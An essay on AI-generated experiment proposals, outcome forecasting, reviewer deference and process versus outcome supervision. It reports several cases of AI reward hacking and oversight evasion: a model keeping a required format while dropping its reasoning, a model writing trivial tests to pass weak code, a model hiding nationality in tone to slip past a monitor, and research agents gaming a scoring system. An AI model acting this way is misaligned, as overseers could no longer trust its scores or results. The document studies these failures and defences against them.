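There is little direct evidence about where these forecasts are accurate. The closest comes from a test on Wen's set of 33 unpublished ideas, about half of them from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The predictor was a version of GPT-4.1, so the test doesn't show how well a model judges its own ideas. Its accuracy was lower on these ideas than on published pairs, but that could have many causes, including chance.

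A laboratory would detect the problem by having two models from different developers each propose experiments, then having each model forecast the results of both sets before anyone runs them. Suppose 10% of the experiments in each set work. If model A gives its own proposals an average 40% chance of working and model B's proposals 20%, it overestimates its own by 30 percentage points and B's by only 10. That difference indicates that A's forecasts share an error with its proposals, and the laboratory should then use A's forecasts only for B's proposals. Forecasts cost about 40 cents each in the study by Wang and colleagues, which is almost nothing compared with the cost of the experiments.

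This comparison misses errors that both models share, such as a false claim that appears in many papers. To catch those, the laboratory needs a forecast from a different kind of source, such as a physical simulation or a simple statistical method fitted to its own data. These methods also have serious faults, as the Nanochat case shows, but their faults differ from the models', so a large disagreement between the forecasts shows which proposals deserve a closer look.

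#### Proposals written to please the predictor

The tests described so far gave the predictor a fixed set of ideas. Wen et al. and Mule et al. also suggest using its predictions as a reward for training AI systems to propose better ideas. Those systems would then learn to propose ideas that the predictor scores highly, including ideas it scores highly by mistake.

The more proposals a predictor ranks, the more likely its top choices are to be errors. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 triggers an error that ranks it above every sound proposal. The chance that at least one such proposal is present is 1.6% in a group of 16 but 99.3% in a list of 5,000, so the top-ranked proposal in the longer list is almost certainly an error. A predictor that does well at choosing 3 experiments out of 16 may therefore do badly at choosing 3 out of 5,000. Training a model to propose experiments that the predictor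 rates highly has the same problem, because it amounts to searching a far longer list.

The evidence for this worry is mostly indirect. Urania's designs exploited the fact that physicists had calculated sensitivity at only a few frequencies. Mule and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and for presenting its reasoning in the right format. Partway through training, the model stopped reasoning but kept the format and still received the reward. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. This shows how readily a model can learn to exploit a loophole during training, but the loophole was in a format rule rather than a forecast of an experiment, so the result doesn't show how many loopholes an outcome predictor has.

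Real experiments can show whether the search is exploiting errors in the forecasts. The laboratory periodically runs a few top-ranked proposals and compares the results with the forecasts. If forecast gains keep rising while measured gains stay flat, the proposer is getting better forecasts without producing better experiments. Wang and colleagues describe a system called WMRL that includes real runs in training. Most of its rewards come from a language model's forecasts, but some come from real runs, which correct the forecasts' bias.

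Two other checks need no experiments. A second predictor, trained on different data and never used in the search, should also forecast better results as the search proceeds. The laboratory can also rewrite each proposal in a plain standard form that keeps the method and removes any promises of success. If the forecast drops after the rewrite, it depended on the wording. Mule and colleagues found that paraphrasing the winning idea barely affected their trained models, but nobody had written those descriptions to get favorable forecasts from the models.

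The risk grows the more the proposer revises its proposals to improve their forecasts. Using a predictor once, to rank a finished list, creates few chances for error. If a laboratory lets an AI system revise each proposal until the predictor gives a favorable forecast, there are thousands of chances for error, and the laboratory should expect the forecasts to become less reliable as the revisions accumulate.

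## Why reviewers defer to AI proposals or dismiss them

Even an accurate forecast helps only if the people choosing experiments give it the right weight, and they can give it too much or too little. Deference means accepting a proposal because an AI made it, more readily than the AI's track record warrants. Dismissal means rejecting a proposal because it is unfamiliar or comes from an AI, more readily than the evidence warrants. Whether a reviewer has made either error depends on the evidence available at the time of the decision, not on how the experiment turns out. For example, if a proposal has a 5% chance of success and needs only a 1% chance to break even, a laboratory that runs it has not deferred, even if the experiment fails.

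### Why blanket rules do not help

Suppose a laboratory receives 200 AI proposals, and the evidence supports testing 20 of them. For simplicity, assume that all the reviewers' mistakes come from how they treat the AI.

| | Worth testing | Not worth testing |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept | 12 (correct) | 36 (deference) |
| Reviewers reject | 8 (dismissal) | 144 (correct) |

A manager who worries about deference might require a second approval for every AI proposal. If this halves acceptances in both columns, cases of deference fall from 36 to 18, but dismissals rise from 8 to 14. A manager who worries about dismissal might instead tell reviewers to accept AI proposals when in doubt. If this halves rejections in both columns, dismissals fall from 8 to 4, but cases of deference rise from 36 to 108. A rule that treats all AI proposals alike can reduce one error only by increasing the other.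 To reduce both, reviewers have to get better at judging which column a proposal belongs in.

### How far an AI's endorsement should move a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer gives an idea a 5% chance of working, and an AI system endorses 60% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. An endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, which raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. If the system evaluates the idea and does not endorse it, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and the probability falls to about 2.6%. If the break-even probability is 10%, the endorsement justifies a test that the reviewer would otherwise refuse. The endorsement would not change the decision if the break-even probability were 1%, when the laboratory should run the test either way, or 20%, when it should not run the test at all.

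An AI that endorses everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its endorsement leaves the probability at 5%, however confident it sounds. Some models come close to endorsing everything. When Bao and colleagues compared how scientists and language models rated the same kinds of hypotheses, the scientists gave weak ideas harsh scores, but the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. These were 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may discriminate better. A laboratory can check its own system by including some proposals that the laboratory has already tested but whose results it hasn't published, and counting how many of the failures the system endorses.

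As with DeepScientist's success rate, the starting 5% must not already reflect the AI's own selection.

A good track record on familiar proposals may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Suppose the same system endorses 50% of bad ideas when they are unfamiliar, and still endorses 60% of good ones. Its likelihood ratio for unfamiliar ideas is only 1.2, so its endorsement raises the probability that an idea is good from 5% to about 6%. The overall record could hide this. If a tenth of the bad ideas in the record were unfamiliar, the system would have endorsed 23% of all bad ideas, and its likelihood ratio would appear to be 2.6. Scoring the system separately on proposals that puzzle experts would reveal the difference.

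### Should the better forecaster's view replace the reviewer's?

If an AI system forecasts experiments better than a reviewer does, it may seem that the reviewer's opinion should not count at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. The AI system has forecast experiments more accurately than the reviewer.
2. It is also more accurate on proposals like this one.
3. The reviewer knows nothing relevant that the system has not taken into account.
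4. If so, mixing the reviewer's opinion into the forecast will make it less accurate.
5. Therefore, the reviewer should adopt the system's forecast.

Support for premise 4 comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose reasoning *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) calls the Track Record Argument. Suppose a system picks the better of two proposals 80% of the time, a reviewer does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right about 63% of the time. A reviewer who always follows the system is right 80% of the time. A reviewer who follows their own opinion in a random half of the disagreements is right 75% of the time.

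People find this kind of consistency difficult. Lackey describes experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. People predict green about 75% of the time, so they are right in 62.5% of cases. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applies Raz's idea to belief in general. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, she argues that the fact that an authority believes a claim, p, "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". Philosophers call this preemption. The person still has those other reasons but should not weigh them against the authority's view.

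Lackey objects that preemption leaves people unable to reject obvious falsehoods. If someone regards a pastor as an authority on morals, and the pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, then under preemption that person would have to believe the claim despite overwhelming evidence against it. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with all the other evidence.

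In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann replies that a claim can seem outrageous simply because the listener lacks the relevant knowledge. If a logic teacher tells a beginner that an argument is valid, the beginner should accept this even if the argument looks clearly invalid. Krenn's disbelief in a ten-dimensional state was a similar reaction, although Krenn was no beginner. Grundmann still allows people to reject an authority's claim for reasons from outside its field. Jäger's summary of these reasons in *Epistemic Authority* (2022) includes a logical mistake, disagreement among authorities, and a conflict with what another discipline has established. A reviewer who cannot judge a proposal's biology can therefore still reject it if they notice that its arithmetic is wrong.

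For choosing experiments, much of this dispute depends on premise 3. Raz explicitly assumes that no other relevant information is available, but scientists often have some. Bao and colleagues point out that much of what researchers know about failure stays in abandoned notebooks, rejected grants and conversations within laboratories, and that little of it enters AI training data. A reviewer who remembers a similar experiment failing should not ignore it just because the AI performs better on average.

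Preemption, in which reviewers replace their own evidence with the AI's opinion, also wastes evidence when the reviewer and the AI agree. Suppose the AI's endorsement and the reviewer's pilot data are independent and each have a likelihood ratio of 3. Together they raise a 5% chance to 32%, but the endorsement alone raises it only to 14%. Jäger made a related objection in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016).

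Premise 2 is doubtful for strange proposals. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should normally defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- The system shows systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
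- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Proposals outside expert priors will often be outside the system's validated domain too, so Lange's default would rarely apply to them. But this doesn't justify relying on intuition instead of the base rate, because reviewers' own records on such proposals may be no better.

Reviewers can test premise 3 by giving the system their information. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) describes treating an adviser as a guru, which roughly means believing what you expect the adviser would believe if given your extra evidence. Reviewers don't have to guess this with a language model, because they can add the failed attempt from 2019 to the prompt and ask for a new forecast. The model may lower its forecast in response to any objection, so the reviewer should also try a few objections that are known to be wrong.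 If those lower the forecast just as much, the change is only weak evidence for the real objection.

### Aversion and appreciation

Experiments on how people use algorithmic advice have produced apparently opposite results. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 2,367 participants chose whether a statistical model or a person, usually themselves, would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The forecasts were about either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before choosing, some participants saw how the model's earlier forecasts had turned out, while others saw the person's results, both, or neither.

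The model was more accurate in every study, with people's errors 15–29% larger than the model's in predictions about students and 90–97% larger in predictions about airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of the people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, and this group was among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a person's larger errors did not consistently lower confidence in the person. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use the model "algorithm aversion".

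Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The advice was identical for everyone, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The main measure was

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

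Participants moved further towards the advice if they had read that an algorithm produced it. Participants guessing a man's weight from a photograph moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward advice they thought came from an algorithm, compared with 30% for advice they thought came from people. For example, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and received advice of 163 would move 45% of the way by settling on 152. The figures were 37% and 21% for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 38% and 26% for guesses about romantic attraction. When 119 researchers tried to predict the attraction result, on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

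The two sets of findings are compatible, as Logg and colleagues explain. Their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants who had not seen the model's results either preferred the model or had no clear preference. People also favour their own opinions over other people's. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another person's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own.

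Together, these results suggest that reviewers might start out too trusting of an AI system and later become too dismissive. Most AI proposals fail, so the failures will be highly visible. If 2% of proposals succeed, there is a 36% chance that 50 in a row will fail. A laboratory with a break-even probability of 1% should keep testing after such a run, but its reviewers may well have lost patience. Before the first experiment, the laboratory could calculate how many failures to expect and agree on how many would justify stopping.

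Expertise makes people less willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 online participants and 70 professionals in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. Ignoring it was sometimes right, since the advised probability of one event that did happen was only 12%. Over the three forecasts, though, the professionals' reluctance made them less accurate than the online participants who received algorithmic advice.

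### Physicians with an AI adviser

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In triage, reviewers risk the second error when they see only an AI's shortlist and never ask what it left out.

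*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured deference and dismissal separately. In the experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology were each given 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches the medical literature and cites sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

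In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these and failed to in 61. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these.

| Policy | Right advice not taken | Right answer given up for wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
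| Physicians' own choices | 61 | 17 | 82.6% |
| Always follow CORA | 0 | 48 | 87.5% |
| Never follow CORA | 171 | 0 | 70.8% |

Physicians would have given more correct answers by always following CORA than they did by choosing when to follow it, as Raz's argument predicts. When exactly one of the two, physician or CORA, was right, it was CORA 78% of the time. A physician who knew this and could not spot CORA's errors should have followed it. But always following CORA would also have nearly tripled the number of cases in which a physician gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one, which may matter more than overall accuracy if those errors are the dangerous ones.

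Citations had a large effect on the physicians. When they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But their resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 34.8%. CORA was more likely to be right when sources seemed to support its answer, but the physicians reacted to this too strongly. When they saw no supporting source, they mostly kept their own answers, even though CORA was right in 50 of the 75 such cases where either CORA or the physician was right, but not both.

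Chanda and colleagues did not assign citation support at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more inclined to read a source as supporting it, so we cannot tell how much of the effect the citations caused. The figure for how often physicians resisted wrong answers that sources appeared to support is also based on only 23 cases.

These physicians took advice much more readily than the national security professionals did. This may be because the physicians received a reasoned answer with sources, while the professionals received only a number. It may also be because a multiple-choice question leaves less room for people's own theories than a forecast about world politics. No experiment has tested these explanations separately. Reviewers of research proposals are in a different position from both groups, because CORA answered 87.5% of its questions correctly,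 while most AI proposals fail. If an AI recommends all its own ideas, a reviewer who always follows it will run every proposal.

### What the label "AI" does

People often mark down work when they learn that an AI produced it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people compared literary passages by Raymond Queneau and GPT-4, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The labels shifted preferences towards the passage labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points. Readers praised a feature under one label and criticised it under the other.

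Judging experiments is very different from judging literature, and the evidence on scientists is less direct. Bao and colleagues found that senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue AI hypotheses, even though seniority had no clear relationship with how novel, feasible or probable scientists rated the hypotheses. This looks like dismissal of AI proposals, but it could also be that senior scientists are equally reluctant to pursue a human stranger's ideas, or have less time.

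The penalty for AI authorship seems to disappear when scientists do not know the source. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) describes a test with one human-written and three AI-written proposals for each of eight research projects. Four human reviewers, who did not know which were which, rated the AI proposals about as highly as the human ones. In a randomised trial reported in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), researchers edited abstracts written by people or by AI. Expert reviewers then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts without knowing who had written the originals, and the source made no difference to their decisions. Hazra and colleagues also cite an experiment on German theses, in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written even when the labels were false.

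None of these studies showed scientists the same research proposal under different labels, which would be the most direct test. A laboratory could easily run this test by telling only half its reviewers where each proposal came from.

A reviewer can be justified in giving an AI proposal a lower probability of success. If 10% of a laboratory's human proposals succeed and 2% of its AI proposals do, the AI label is evidence against a proposal, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.18, and a reviewer who knows those rates should use them. Lowering the probability further than the rates justify is dismissal, and so is counting the label again after a pilot experiment has tested the idea.

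AI reviewers have these problems too. In the physics study, they scored AI-written proposals about a point higher than human-written ones, without being told which were which. When they are told, the bias can reverse. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers read identical papers with different statements about the use of AI. Every reviewer gave lower ratings when told that an AI had done all the work, but they showed no sign of penalizing papers when told that it had only assisted.

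### What reduces the errors

#### Recording a judgement first

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research which found that people over-rely on an AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. But Chanda's physicians all answered first and still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. Deciding first might also make people more likely to dismiss the AI's recommendation, because people who have formed an opinion tend to give too little weight to anyone else's. In a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less than having the advice at all.

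A better reason to record judgements first is that the laboratory can then measure both errors. Without the physicians' first answers, nobody could have counted the 61 cases in which they ignored good advice or the 17 in which they followed bad advice. A laboratory that records each reviewer's probability before and after they see the AI's forecast, and then runs enough of the proposals, can tell its reviewers whether they change their estimates too much or too little.

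#### Hiding the source

Hiding a proposal's source stops reviewers from reacting to the AI label, but it also hides the system's track record, which is legitimate evidence. A laboratory can still use the record by working in two stages. Reviewers first estimate the chance of success from an unlabelled proposal. Someone else then converts that estimate to odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio calculated from the source's record, so the reviewers' feelings about AI don't affect the calculation.

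Blinding has limits. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes evidence that readers penalise text for seeming AI-written when they know they are reading a mix of AI and human writing. Reviewers of a mixed list might therefore become suspicious of any polished proposal, including those written by people. The physics study also shows that AI reviewers still favour AI-written text when names are removed.

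#### Asking for a forecast

If reviewers gave a probability of success as well as a verdict, the laboratory could distinguish doubt about the ideas from reluctance like that of the senior scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed. It could also score the forecasts once the results arrive. But we lack direct evidence that asking for forecasts reduces deference or dismissal.

Letting reviewers adjust the AI's forecasts may also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A laboratory could start with the AI's forecast and let reviewers adjust it within a fixed limit, giving a reason for each change. This is compatible with recording a judgement first only if reviewers commit to their own estimate before seeing the AI's. The limit should not apply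 when a reviewer has a decisive objection, such as a known hazard or a failed attempt that the system had no record of.

#### Explanations

Explanations can make reviewers defer more to AI proposals. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained a significant number of errors. However, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

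This suggests asking the AI for a claim that reviewers can check instead of an argument for its proposal. For MELVIN's two-crystal design, a useful explanation would have been that one crystal can emit all four photons, because a physicist could verify that with a calculation, unlike a long account of why the design was promising. When the explanation relies on citations, somebody who has not seen the AI's conclusion should read the sources and write down what they show. The reviewer can then compare that summary with the AI's claim, instead of judging whether a source supports an answer that already looks right.

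## Approving proposals in advance or grading them by results

Asking an AI for a claim that reviewers can check works well for a single proposal. But an AI system that plans and runs its own experiments makes many choices a day, and its overseers must decide what to focus on. They can use process supervision, approving each step in advance because they see why it is a good one, or outcome supervision, letting the system proceed and grading it by its results. The choice matters a great deal for proposals that fall outside experts' prior beliefs, because a good result may be the only evidence for them.

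### Approving a step because it makes sense

In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process supervision in a piece published by Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They begin with an example from engineering, the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work before they could observe it working, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

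To supervise an AI system in this way, people divide a long task into short steps that each make sense alone, then demonstrate each step or give feedback on it. Stuhlmüller and Byun's example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person:

1. Decide what kind of supplement and what benefits the question is about.
2. Search for relevant papers.
3. Check whether each study was randomised, had an acceptable risk of bias and covered people like the one asking.
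4. Discard the studies that fail any check.
5. Summarise the rest, or broaden the question and return to step 2 if none remain.

A person can check all these steps without knowing whether iron supplements work. The method therefore suits tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to be useful, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions. It also removes the incentive to game a measure of the outcome, because the system's feedback does not depend on such a measure.

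Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training a whole system on its final results will almost always do better on any single measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained that way replaced ones that people had built from meaningful parts. Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe a compromise, in which an AI business adviser considers only actions that look sensible to a person in advance and uses predicted returns to choose among them. Similarly, a laboratory could use an outcome predictor to rank only the proposals that its scientists understand.

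### Tricks that take several steps

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. It can learn to take an early step that looks harmless but makes a high reward easier to get later. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to prevent this even when the overseer cannot detect it.

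Ordinary training chooses the action at step *i* that maximises the expected value of

*r<sub>i</sub>* + *γr*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>*i*+2</sub> + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces all the later rewards with an approval score, *a*:

*r<sub>i</sub>* + *a<sub>i</sub>*.

Training then proceeds as follows:

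1. The system takes one step.
2. The overseer rewards the step's immediate quality and adds approval for how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what follows.
3. Training adjusts the system to earn more on that step alone.
4. The system takes its next step, and nothing it earns there counts towards the previous one.

The system can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

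Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA and the same evaluator, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

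Suppose an evaluator gives thorough tests 0.90 and simple tests 0.88, and the code then passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the simple ones. Ordinary training without discounting adds the pass rate to the evaluator's score, so it favours simple tests, by 1.88 to 1.50. MONA trains the first step on the evaluator's score alone, so it favours thorough tests. But it would favour simple tests if the evaluator mistakenly gave them 0.95. MONA removes the incentive for tricks that need several steps, but not for a single bad step that looks good to the evaluator.

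In another test, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but identical finances as a cause for concern when the applicant was English. The monitor flagged almost nothing. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and its decisions did not change when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality.

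#### Where the approval comes from

The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the AI finishes the task.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team.
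4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result.
5. The AI finishes the task in a simulation, and the overseer uses the result.
6. The AI finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer uses the result.

The last option is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than carrying it out. They also tested a method close to the fourth, in which a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision and the result of that decision determined the approval. The trick reappeared when the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality without any explicit mention of it.

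Outcome predictors belong to the third method. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that the model was cheating. The overseer would then approve the step without being told why the forecast was high. If a score can be gamed, an accurate forecast of a high score is therefore not enough to justify approving a proposal.

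A laboratory can still use pilot experiments to decide what to run. Farquhar and colleagues warn about results that the AI system is trained to improve. As with outcome predictors, the risk is small if the laboratory picks once from a finished list, but grows if the system can keep revising its proposals in response to the pilot results.

#### Good ideas that nobody understands

Requiring approval in advance loses good proposals that the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who saw how good it was only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. An overseer would probably also have withheld approval from MELVIN's ten-dimensional design, since Krenn first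 took it for a bug.

In the earlier invented example of expert review, this would mean losing 70 of the 100 ideas that work. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how far the laboratory can trust the score. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the score is flawed, a strange strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may have exploited the flaw, and people often cannot tell which. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose mistakes people could no longer detect. They do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too limited to need it.

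The loss is smaller if the overseer approves the test rather than the idea. Adhikari could not see why Urania's detector should work, but he could easily see why an independent calculation of its noise would be a sensible next step. To approve a test, the overseer needs to understand what it would measure, what it would cost and what harm it could do. People can often judge these things even for an idea they find absurd.

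Farquhar and colleagues also advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately. For research, that might be one experiment but not a six-month programme. They suggest letting the AI explain a step before the overseer scores it, but warn that this gives the AI another way to make a bad step look good.

### Nine agents and one score

The nearest test of grading by results comes from two Anthropic studies in which AI agents did alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. For the April 2026 study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem that is outcome-gradable, meaning that a trusted measurement can score success. The problem is how to train a strong model using only the often mistaken labels of a weaker one. It is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than they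 are. The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score).

The best possible score is the one the strong model gets when trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the best possible score is 80%, and a new method reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel for five days, or about 800 agent-hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings and code. Their best method reached 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000.

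The agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One idea that Wen and colleagues call "alien" is Overlap Density, which reached 0.75. It checks whether training examples that the strong model represents similarly received the same label from the weak model, combines this with three related measures, and trains on the half of the data that scores best. Each step is easy to follow. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took much less time than coming up with them would have. A human approver would therefore have struggled mainly to believe that the method would work, rather than to understand it, and such doubts predicted results poorly here.

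Fixing the plan in advance also hurt the agents' results. In development runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale, agents did worse when they had to follow a set sequence of planning, coding and testing. Without one, they often tested an idea's main assumption with a quick, small experiment before committing to full training. Agents also did much worse when they worked from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work. A laboratory that approves a fixed list of proposals may run into the same problem. It could instead approve a direction and a budget, and let the agents choose each experiment after seeing the last result.

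#### Transfer to other problems

The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 exaggerates the agents' advantage. They spent far more hours on the problem than the two researchers did, and could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked. Part of the 0.97 could therefore reflect methods that happened to suit one test set. The researchers checked this by applying the two best methods to new kinds of data, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the results:

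| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-tuned baseline | 0.23 | not given | about half of 0.47 |
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best method | not given | 0.75 | made results worse |

The best method carried over well to mathematics and partly to code. The second-best method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code. A laboratory could not have foreseen this from the original score alone.

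A trial in Anthropic's own training system, on the larger model Claude Sonnet 4, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the full report says it was one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore does not show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the larger model's opinions was too simple, and they tried only one idea.

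#### Gaming the score

Some agents raised their scores by exploiting patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring system instead of solving the problem. The researchers had worked hard to make the tests resistant to gaming, but none of them had predicted these tricks. When they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

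Testing on harder examples of the same kind did not always expose the problem, because some shortcuts worked on those too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. People also have to read the methods, because an unknown shortcut that works on every available test would also score well.

### Thirty ideas from experienced researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems instead of one. Each problem was a kind of bad behaviour in a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and had about 30 minutes to train the model with each method they tried.

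Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. The evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. If a method closes 60%, 60% and 0% of the distance on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore can't get a good overall score by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring another. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

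On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Methods chosen with the help of that benchmark also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. That version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This result is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, although the agents had used the same kind of audit to choose their method.

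For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that result.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them, while the agents tried one method after another. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If every idea were equally good and every score had the same random error, the best of 150 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per problem, would average about 1.0. The hidden benchmark shows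 that the agents' methods worked, but the comparison with people used the scores the agents had been trying to raise.

#### Does a human-chosen direction help?

Chen and colleagues also started 30 sets of runs from a human idea and 30 without one. Agents that started from a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, and could then change or abandon it. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Both groups had access to the same survey of published research, so the result suggests that an expert's choice of starting idea added little to what was already in the literature, not that human knowledge was useless.

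In April, by contrast, directions helped. Nine agents given different but vague starting points did much better than nine given none. The agents without starting points soon converged on similar ideas and reached a PGR a little under 0.7. The directions may have helped by leading the agents to try different ideas, not by being good directions. But in August the variety of the agents' ideas was unrelated to their success, so we do not yet know when variety matters.

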